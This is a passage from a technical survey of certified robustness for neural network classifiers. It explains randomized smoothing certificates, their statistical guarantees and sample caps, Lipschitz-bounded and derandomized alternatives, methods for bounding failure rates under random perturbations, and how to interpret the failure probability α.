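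If there are only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Many implementations use this shorter formula even with a thousand classes, because it requires only one probability. However, the shorter formula certifies nothing when pA is below 1/2, while the general formula still can. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, for example, the general formula gives a radius of about 0.18.

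The general formula also needs more careful statistics. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that some earlier work divided α by two because the formula contains two probabilities, but this is not enough because the same samples also determine which two classes enter the formula. Dividing α by the number of classes is safe but needlessly conservative when there are 1,000 classes. They instead use a first batch of samples to merge the unlikely classes into groups, and typically need only three to five groups.

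Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier, such as the half-space, has exactly the stated probabilities at x but makes g change its answer at x + δ. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues give an example where the input is a single number and σ = 1. The base classifier f returns class B on a short interval around 0 and class A everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, f returns A on 54% of noisy copies of 0, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving away from 0 in either direction makes A more likely, so g returns A everywhere. Proving a larger radius here requires knowing more about f. Delattre and colleagues use the network's sensitivity near x, but they can only estimate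 it, so their larger radii are not certificates.

### A theorem and a sampled premise

The reasoning behind a smoothing certificate has two parts:

- **Theorem:** if f returns A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, where p is above 1/2, then g returns A everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(p) of x.
- **Premise:** f does return A with probability at least p on noisy copies of this particular x.

The theorem's conclusion follows from its premise with certainty. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) formalized an extended version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The probability in the premise is also fixed, because the weights and σ determine it. But nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the certifier has to estimate it from samples. An unlucky set of samples can make the estimate too high, and the certificate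 may then be false.

Cohen and colleagues call their certifying program CERTIFY. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. It runs f on n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x and takes the most frequent answer, A, as its guess.
2. It runs f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many return A.
3. From this count, it calculates a lower bound on the probability of A that is too high in at most a fraction α = 0.001 of runs.
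4. If the bound is above 1/2, it returns A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains, which means that it issues no certificate.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson limit. It generalizes the confidence bound that an earlier section derived for runs without failures, and the same conditions apply. The limit is the probability at which the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α.

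CERTIFY uses a separate first batch to guess the most frequent class because choosing the class and calculating the bound from the same samples would favour whichever class was overrepresented by chance. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, CERTIFY usually abstains. The guarantee still holds because the guessed class would have a true probability below 1/2, so a bound above 1/2 would be one of the errors that α already covers.

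Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies return A. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.145. If the true probability were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%. On the two-input network, where the exact radius is 1.245, a typical run of CERTIFY would return about 1.22.

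If all 100,000 copies return A, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that CERTIFY can return with these settings. Even if f returned A for every input, which would make g robust at any distance, CERTIFY would report a radius of only 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop abruptly to zero at this cap. More samples raise the cap slowly. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples that all return A, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

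### The classifier that actually runs

The certificate covers g, not f, which may still be fragile close to x. For example, f might misclassify a small region near x that contains 0.1% of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, this region might lower the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.989 and the radius from 1.163 to 1.145. An attacker could still fool f by moving x into the region, though g's vote would hardly change.

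Nobody can run g, because its definition involves exact probabilities, so a deployed system has to estimate the winner of the vote from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues do this with a program called PREDICT, which is separate from CERTIFY. It runs f on n noisy copies and compares the counts for the two most frequent classes. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split, PREDICT abstains. Otherwise it returns the leading class. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

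With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns an answer when the samples split 67 to 33 but abstains when they split 66 to 34. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassified, so they reduced accuracy only slightly. PREDICT was correct on 65% of images with 100 samples and 69% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, while certifying one image on the same hardware took 110 seconds.

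An attacker can exploit these abstentions. The certificate guarantees that A leads throughout the radius, but the lead may be tiny near the edge. For the certificate with a bound of 0.989 and a radius of 1.145, an attack of length 1.1 could, in the worst case, reduce the probability of A to 54%. The answer of g would still be A, but PREDICT with 100 samples would abstain more than 99% of the time. A system that has to give an answer, such as a moving car's vision system, could fail this way without returning a wrong class.

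One remedy is to certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. By the half-space bound, the probability of A stays at or above q within a distance of

σ × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

In the same example, A keeps at least 75% of the votes within a distance of 0.81. At 75%, PREDICT with 100 samples gives an answer about 97% of the time.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, build this step into the guarantee. Their predictors output numbers instead of classes, such as the future path of another car. The half-space bound limits how far an attack can lower the probability that one noisy run falls in a given region. From that limit, they calculate the probability that a prediction combining N noisy runs falls there too. Their guarantee therefore covers the predictor that actually runs, not only an ideal average.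 The theorem behind all these methods also assumes exact arithmetic and perfectly Gaussian noise, which real software only approximates.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, so a figure such as 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

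Better base classifiers have since raised these figures. Sun and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf diffusion model followed by an off-the-shelf large image classifier. At σ = 0.5, the combination had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. They used 10,000 samples per image, which lowers the cap to 3.2σ, or 1.6, so this classifier cannot certify any image at radius 2.0. Raising σ to 1.0 gave a certified accuracy of 24.0% at radius 2.0, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.4% to 56.0%.

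Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The proof requires σ to be constant within the certified radius, because an attack might otherwise change the answer by changing σ. They therefore chose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certified that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of α. After additional training, this system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. One classifier covers the whole range, but at each of these radii one of the two fixed noise levels certifies more images.

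The main deterministic competitors are Lipschitz-bounded networks. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate, which for ℓ2 distance is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 0.99. The calculation takes one run of the network and involves no sampling.

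It is hard to obtain a small enough L. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper limit, but in an ordinary network this limit is far too high. Delattre and colleagues calculated limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹³, depending on training, for ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier. They estimated its actual sensitivity near typical inputs at between 4 and 235. Lipschitz-bounded networks solve this problem by using only layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

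Smoothing relies on the same principle. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of a class gives a function of the input whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. If the class has probability p at an input, the function equals Φ⁻¹(p) there and cannot fall to 0, where the probability is 1/2, within a distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Noise thus provides a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the layers.

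| ℓ2 radius | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smoothed ResNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues | not given | 56.1% | Statistical, 2,000 samples |
| 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | Deterministic, one run |
| 0.5 | Smoothed ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | α = 0.001, 100,000 samples |
| 0.5 | Denoised smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 64.4% | α = 0.001, 10,000 samples |
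| 1.0 | Smoothed ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | α = 0.001, 100,000 samples |
| 1.0 | Denoised smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% | α = 0.001, 10,000 samples |
| 1.0 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | Deterministic, one run |

The figures for radius 0.14 include a smoothed network from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), and the two LipNeXt rows come from separately trained networks. Smoothing leads by 15 percentage points at radius 0.14 and by 30 at radius 1.0. Part of this lead comes from pre-training rather than the certification method, because denoised smoothing can use the strongest pre-trained networks available, while a Lipschitz-bounded network has to learn everything under its restrictions. The guarantees also differ, because only the smoothing certificates can be false through unlucky sampling.

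On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the two approaches are much closer. LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images, reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42 and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. For denoised smoothing at σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues report 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 86.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

Certifying with a much lower α requires relatively few extra samples. In the example with 99,000 agreeing samples out of 100,000, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.145 to 1.135. Keeping the cap at 3.81σ with the lower α takes twice as many samples. This weakens the objection by Hu and colleagues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower α would require significantly more samples. A stronger objection is that smoothing requires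 a lot of computation at any α. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a modern graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network needs a single run.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. They replace most of the sampling with a quick test calibrated on a set of typical inputs. On average over future inputs, at most a chosen share pass the test even though an attack has changed their answers, but there is no guarantee for any individual input. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, 56% of images passed, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the method used 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000.

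### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ distance

Gaussian smoothing suits ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ limit of r lets an attacker change all d coordinates by r, which amounts to an ℓ2 distance of r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The adaptive classifier of Sun and colleagues certifies about 9% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75. The networks with certified training from the previous section certify 35.5% of images at the same ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with a deductive guarantee.

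The problem grows with image size. On a full-size ImageNet image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Because of the cap, CERTIFY with 100,000 samples could reach this only with σ above 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues note, because a viewer can average neighbouring pixels. But an image four times as wide and high tolerates only about four times as much noise, and √d also grows by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius at best stays the same.

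Other kinds of noise face the same limit. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ, the average of all d coordinates varies only by about σ/√d. An attack that brightens every pixel by r shifts this average by r. A base classifier that used only average brightness would change its output once r was a few times σ/√d, and the class probabilities at x cannot rule out such a classifier. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved a limit of this form in 2020, and Avrim Blum and colleagues proved a related one that also covers noise with dependent coordinates. Both results apply to certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box, but not to methods that examine its weights.

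### Smoothing without sampling

For some kinds of noise, the vote has so few possible outcomes that a program can check them all. Derandomized smoothing does this to calculate the premise exactly. The certificate is then deductive, and the deployed system computes g instead of estimating it.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced the idea in 2020 for patch attacks, in which the attacker can change everything inside a small square. Their base classifier classifies one vertical band of the image at a time, and each band position gets one vote. An image 32 pixels wide, with four-pixel bands that wrap around at the edge, produces 32 votes. A patch five pixels wide overlaps at most eight bands, so it can change at most eight votes. If A wins 25 to 7, the attack can at worst reduce this to 17 to 15, and A still wins. DRSM, a malware detector that Shoumik Saha and colleagues published in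 2024, applies similar reasoning to segments of a program file.

Levine and Feizi later extended the approach to ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. In one version of their method, the noise comes from rounding each pixel value to a grid with a random offset. If the grid lines are a distance s apart and an attack changes a pixel by a smaller amount t, a grid line separates the old value from the new one with probability t/s. The probability that the attack changes the base classifier's input is at most the sum of these probabilities over all pixels, which is the ℓ1 distance divided by s. If A has probability p, it therefore keeps its majority within an ℓ1 radius of s × (p − 1/2).

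The chances can be added up even when the offsets are not independent, so one random number can set the offset for every pixel. Because pixel values come in steps of 1/255, that number needs only a limited set of possible values. With s = 4 there are 1,020 of them, so running the network once for each gives the exact value of p. If the network outputs A in 95% of these runs, the certified ℓ1 radius is 1.8, with no chance of sampling error. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, where the proof relies on independent noise in every coordinate and the noise can take a continuum of values.

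## Estimating how often random perturbations change the answer

Randomized smoothing uses noise statistics to prove a worst-case guarantee for a smoothed version of the network. A certificate of probabilistic robustness applies to the original network but is weaker, because it only bounds the failure rate under a stated distribution. Some methods for obtaining this bound use only sampling, some use only deduction, and several combine the two.

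### Counting failures

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo, the counting procedure behind the confidence bound in the first section. On the two-input network with c = 1.99, a run of 1,000 uniform draws misses the failing region about 8% of the time. The tester then has a true bound on the failure rate but no evidence that the answer changes at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

The main advantage of Monte Carlo is that the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the network. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that about 50,000 samples are enough to estimate any failure rate to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence, and about five million are enough to estimate it to within a tenth of a point. These numbers are the same for a network with two inputs as for one with 150,000, because the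 calculation uses only whether each sample failed.

### Why a low failure rate does not exclude an attack

Consider a score that is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, where every weight is either 1 or −1. A perturbation may change each input by at most 1, and the answer changes once the score has shifted by 1,536 in the harmful direction. An attacker can change the answer by raising or lowering each input by 0.5, half the allowed amount, depending on the sign of its weight.

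Now suppose that each change is an independent random number, uniform between −1 and 1. The 3,072 contributions mostly cancel, and the total shift has a standard deviation of only 32. A failure requires a shift 48 times as large. For a sum S of n independent terms, each with mean zero and between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / 2n)

With n = 3,072 and t = 1,536, the bound is e^(−384), or about 10^(−167), so no feasible number of samples would reveal a failure. A million samples without a failure would correctly bound the failure rate at three in a million, but the attacker would still succeed on the first attempt.

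Real networks show the same gap in a milder form. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. Among images that it classified correctly, the network kept its answer under 97.2% of uniform random perturbations, but AutoAttack changed the answer on every image. At a radius of 4/255, the network kept its answer under 99.7% of random perturbations, but on only 35% of images under a simple ten-step attack.

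### Rare failures and threshold tests

Plain Monte Carlo becomes expensive when failures are rare. Estimating a rate of one in a million with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million samples. Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar addressed this problem in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, which also gave the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness. They used multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

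1. Draw, say, 1,000 random perturbations and compute the network's margin for each.
2. Find the value that only the lowest tenth of the margins fall below. This value is the first level.
3. Keep the points below the level and copy them until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it above the level.
4. Repeat with the new points until the level reaches zero, where the answer changes.

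Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. With c = 1.999996, the two-input network has a failure rate of one in a million, and the levels fall at margins of about 0.37, 0.04, 0.004 and so on, reaching zero in the sixth round. If the points in every round were independent, the estimate would typically be within about 23% of the true rate. A plain sample of 6,000 points would have a 0.6% chance of containing any failure.

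However, the points are not independent, because they descend from a few survivors. The random steps may also miss a failing region. Suppose one small failing pocket lies among points with high margins, while a broad area elsewhere has low but positive margins. The levels then concentrate the points in the broad area, none of them reaches the pocket, and the estimate is far too low. Cohen and colleagues remarked that the method appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees, so its output is better treated as an estimate than as a certificate.

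A certificate often doesn't require estimating the failure rate, because the user may only want to know whether it is below a threshold. PROVERO, which Baluta, Chua, Meel and Saxena presented in 2021, turns this question into a statistical test. The user chooses a threshold, a tolerance and an error probability. If the true rate is below the threshold, or above the threshold plus the tolerance, PROVERO gives the wrong answer with at most the chosen error probability. Between the two values, either answer is acceptable. The tolerance is necessary because no finite sample can reliably distinguish a rate of exactly 1% from one arbitrarily close to it.

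The test needs more samples when the failure rates it must distinguish are closer together. Distinguishing 1% from 1.1% with a 1% chance of error takes roughly 225,000 samples, while distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes about 6,000. PROVERO therefore starts with easier comparisons and runs the full test only if those are inconclusive, so it needs fewer samples when a network's failure rate is far from the threshold.

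### From linear bounds to probabilities

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed that a verifier's linear bounds can also limit the failure rate, with no sampling. The relaxation described under exact verification encloses the margin between two linear functions of the input. For the two-input network with c = 1.99, these can be

−0.01 − x1 ≤ y ≤ 1.99 − 2·x1

The lower function is positive when x1 is below −0.01, so the answer stays the same on at least 49.5% of the square. The upper function is negative when x1 is above 0.995, so the answer changes on at least 0.25% of it. The failure rate therefore lies between 0.25% and 50.5%. Both limits are proved, although the upper one is very loose.

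The same step works in high dimensions because the distribution of a linear function of the noise is easy to compute or bound. If the noise is Gaussian, the function's value is Gaussian too. If the noise has independent, bounded components, a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's limits the probability of a large shift. The figure of e^(−384) for the linear score is a certificate of this kind, and it shows that deduction can establish failure rates far lower than sampling could confirm.

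When Weng and colleagues describe their certificates as having "at least a 99.99% confidence", they mean the share of perturbations under which the answer holds. The method involves no sampling, so the figure isn't the reliability of a sampling procedure. By letting 0.01% of perturbations fail, they certified radii up to 78.9% larger than CROWN's worst-case radii on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. Each bound covers one rival class, so a ten-class classifier needs nine bounds, and their failure rates add up.

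### Using samples to tighten a verifier's bounds

Samples can also replace part of the deduction. A relaxation needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input of each ReLU. A normal verifier computes limits that are guaranteed to contain every value the ReLU's input can take, but in deep networks they are often far too wide. PT-LiRPA (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*) instead runs the network on random points from the perturbation set and uses the smallest and largest values it observes. These limits are tighter, but they may exclude some of the values the input can take.

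The method comes with two guarantees. According to the weaker one, the final linear bound holds on at least a share R of the perturbation set, with a chosen confidence ψ. For one end of one unit's range, all n samples miss the most extreme 1 − R of the points with probability R^n, so

n = ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R)

samples are enough. With R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, n is about 4,600. The paper applies this formula to both ends of the range together, but the standard theory of tolerance limits requires about 6,600 samples for that. The difference matters little in the experiments, which use 350,000.

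A bound that holds on most of the set doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can look for the points where it fails. Suppose a hidden unit computes the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs from the earlier example. Its true range is −3,072 to 3,072, but the largest value among 350,000 uniform samples is typically about 150. The sampled range is about 20 times too narrow, even though it covers practically every random point.

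The stronger guarantee covers the whole perturbation set and relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest observations in a sample. PT-LiRPA widens each limit by an amount that depends on the gap between the two most extreme samples. This assumes that the extremes follow a particular limiting distribution, whose shape the method has to estimate from the same samples.

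The corrected sample limit can still be below the true maximum. In one of the paper's examples, a network small enough for exact calculation has a maximum output of 18.89, but the corrected limit is 18.83. In PT-LiRPA, Marzari and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the hidden units and then use a linear relaxation, whose looseness provides a safety margin. For the same network, the true minimum is −33.0, CROWN's lower bound is −42, and PT-LiRPA's is −34.9. For one image and a larger handwritten-digit network, an exact solver confirmed that each of PT-LiRPA's ten output ranges contained the true range.

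In tests on ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified average radii up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN's, 3.31 times PROVEN's and 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing. Smoothing certified a larger radius than PT-LiRPA on one of the seven networks. A larger radius in this comparison doesn't mean a better certificate, because the methods certify different things. CROWN's radius covers every perturbation with certainty, while PROVEN's allows up to 1% of perturbations to change the answer. The smoothing radius applies to the smoothed classifier, and PT-LiRPA's depends on an extrapolation from samples.

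### Computing the probability by deduction

Branch and bound can tighten PROVEN's loose limits until they are useful. Boetius and colleagues split the input region into boxes and bound the network's output on each. They count a box's probability as safe if the bounds prove that the answer stays the same throughout the box, and as failing if the bounds prove that it changes throughout. They split the undecided boxes further.

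On the two-input network with c = 1.99, cuts at x1 = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 produce five strips. The linear relaxation proves that the answer is constant on the first four, which make up 93.75% of the square. The answer certainly changes in the region where x1 is above 0.996, which makes up 0.2% of the square. The failure rate is therefore between 0.2% and 6.25%, and more cuts narrow this range.

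Computing such a probability is at least as hard as finding a counterexample. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Even so, in a robustness study of the ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier program, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes. The algorithm can also prove statements about fairness, such as that a hiring network approves disadvantaged applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for others.

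Splitting the inputs is impractical when there are thousands of them. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of ReLU inputs instead. Once all these signs are fixed in a branch, the network is linear there and the bounds on the probability are exact. For c = 1.99, the branch where both ReLUs are active contributes 0.2494% to the failure rate, and the two branches with one active ReLU together add 0.0013%, which gives the exact rate of 0.2506%.

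Wang and Tsiotras compared both kinds of splitting on problems adapted from VNN-COMP 2025. The task was to decide within two minutes whether the network gives the desired output for at least 95% of random perturbations.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Decided by input splitting | Decided by ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
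| ReluSplitter, handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

The right-hand column gives the better of two versions of BaB-prob. Input splitting does better with four or five inputs and much worse with many. PROVEN, which doesn't split, decided 10% of the ACAS Xu problems and 49% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

BaB-prob is sound and complete in theory, but the experiments produced statistical certificates rather than purely deductive ones. Its theorem assumes that the verifier knows the probability of each branch, but a branch is a region with many flat sides, and computing its probability in 3,072 dimensions takes too long. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decided problems and count the remaining decisions as successes too. That confidence is approximate because the formula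 for it requires true probabilities and they used estimates. The formula also doesn't account for the program checking its estimates repeatedly and stopping once they look decisive.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that samples the network only to find roughly where the answer changes, then cuts the input space into boxes along that boundary. CROWN must then prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Because the noise is Gaussian and the boxes are aligned with its axes, a standard formula gives the probability of each box. Unrepresentative samples lead to badly placed cuts and a longer running time, but they cannot make the bound false.

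On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the upper and lower limits was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after one to six and a half minutes of parallel computation. For one network, the probability of a safe output lay between 98.5% and 100%. A basic version of branch and bound did not finish on any of the nine within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points, and a 65-point gap is too wide to tell us almost anything about how safe the controller is.

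Sampling would be far more precise here. The 50,000 samples mentioned earlier would estimate each of these probabilities to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence, and networks this small can process that many inputs almost instantly. The deductive bounds remove the remaining one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, which is a modest gain for a single network with a moderate failure rate. Deduction has a clearer advantage when the claimed failure rate is too low for any sample to support, provided the bounds are tight enough.

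### Whether very unlikely failures matter

Researchers disagree on whether a low failure rate is worth certifying. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that it is. They suggest that, because a network's inputs come from a partly random process, it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. They add that training is also random, so a trained network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and almost every network will fail a standard that requires this.

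Marzari and colleagues object that exact verification treats all failures alike. One adversarial input, even one that differs by a single pixel, prevents a certificate for the whole region, whether that input is isolated or part of a large unsafe area. A failure rate distinguishes these cases. On the two-input network, exact verification returns the same verdict for c = 1.99 and c = 1, although the failure rate is 0.25% for c = 1.99 and 31% for c = 1.

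Training networks for worst-case robustness also reduces their accuracy. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that putting more weight on robustness during training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to soften this trade-off by training networks to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them.

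The main reply is that a low failure rate offers no assurance against a capable attacker, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Mangal and colleagues measure how unlikely an input is under the network's normal input distribution, which does not describe an attacker's choices. The linear score has a failure rate below 10^(−167), but anyone who knows the weights can make it fail every time. Similarly, the image classifier withstood 97% of random perturbations but no attacks.

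The argument for tolerating rare failures is much stronger when there is no attacker, but how rare they must be depends on how often the system runs. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If noise changes the answer on one frame in a million, independently each time, the system fails two or three times a day on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one wrong frame can cause. Knowing the failure rate under sensor noise makes this calculation possible, while a failed attempt at a worst-case proof doesn't show how often failures occur.

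### Who chooses the distribution

A failure rate is defined only for a given distribution of perturbations, and the choice of distribution can matter more than the network. In the linear score example, suppose a single random number between −1 and 1 moves all inputs together, each in the direction given by its weight. The perturbations stay within the same limits, and each input's change, taken alone, is still uniform. But the answer changes whenever the random number passes one half on the harmful side, so the failure rate is 25%, compared with less than 10^(−167) when the inputs changed independently.

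Independent noise is a convenient but unrealistic assumption for many cameras. Wang and colleagues point out that noise may increase in dark parts of an image and that motion blur depends on an object's speed. They say that all earlier work on probabilistic robustness assumes a fixed, known distribution and expects the assessor to justify it for each application, which is often infeasible. A developer who chooses the distribution can also pick one that produces only mild perturbations.

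One proposal is to choose a set of plausible distributions and report the lowest robustness under any of them. This minimum can't fall below worst-case robustness. If the set is unrestricted, the two are equal, because the set then includes distributions that put all their weight on one adversarial example.

To estimate the minimum, Wang and colleagues model the perturbations as a mixture of Gaussians and train a small neural network to adjust the mixture so that the classifier's margin falls. They draw samples from the learned distribution and count failures. For the 18-layer classifier at a radius of 16/255, robustness was 97.2% under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise and 76.3% under a learned distribution that could depend on the image and its label.

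The estimates that Wang and colleagues call conservative are conservative only in comparison with fixed noise. The training finds one bad distribution, but a worse one may exist, so the result is an upper bound on the minimum. Their own figures show that the search can stop before reaching that minimum. Letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the true minimum, yet the estimate rose from 73.3% with image-independent noise to 84.2% with image-dependent noise. The lowest estimate, 64.9%, came from noise that depended only on the label. As with an attack, failing to find a worse distribution does not prove that none exists. Anyone using the method must also justify which distributions belong in the set.

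## How to read the failure probability

CERTIFY, the program that issues randomized smoothing certificates, normally runs with a failure probability α of 0.001. For any fixed input, at most one run in 1,000 issues a false certificate, provided that every run draws fresh noise. α therefore describes how the program performs over many runs, though readers often mistake it for a fact about the network, a particular certificate or the system that uses it.

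### What α bounds

Only the noise varies from run to run. The input, the weights and σ are fixed, so a certificate that the smoothed classifier g predicts the same class everywhere within a given radius is either true or false. Under the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved, a run is an error only if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, and g predicts a different class somewhere within that radius, so a run that abstains is never an error.

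The actual error rate is often below α. An error can occur only if the sampled lower bound on the probability of class A exceeds the true probability. Even then, the certificate may be correct, because g may be more robust than the theorem can prove. With 100,000 samples the bound never exceeds 0.99993, so errors are impossible when the true probability is higher than that.

False certificates also tend to overstate the radius only slightly. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier f returns A on exactly 99% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 1.163. CERTIFY overstates this radius in about one run in 1,000, but by more than 1% in fewer than one run in a million.

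### What α does not mean

A smoothing certificate covers every point within its radius, so if it is true, no altered input in that set changes g's answer. If it is false, the share of altered inputs that change the answer could be tiny or large, and α does not measure that share. It is therefore a misreading to take an α of 0.1% to mean that 0.1% of the altered inputs change the answer. That would be a failure rate, which is a property of the network.

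α limits how often certificates are false, not how often answers are wrong, so it is also a mistake to read α = 0.001 as one failure in 1,000 uses. A true certificate can guarantee that a wrong answer stays the same under small changes to the input. In the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25, the deployed program PREDICT returned the wrong class for 30% of images when run with α = 0.001 and 10,000 samples. Here α only limits how often PREDICT returns a class other than g's, and g itself was wrong on those images.

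The two programs' error probabilities add up, so for one certificate and one later prediction, the chance that either program errs is at most 0.2%. Each further prediction raises that bound by 0.1 percentage points. However, a false certificate does no harm until somebody submits an input on which g's answer changes.

A failure probability of 0.1% means that, for any input, a run of CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This is easy to misread as the chance that a particular certificate is false, which can be much higher. For example, a program could ignore the network and pick a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, issuing a certificate with an enormous radius if the number is 1 and abstaining otherwise. It would meet the same guarantee as CERTIFY because it has only a 0.1% chance of issuing any certificate, but practically all the certificates it issued would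 be false.

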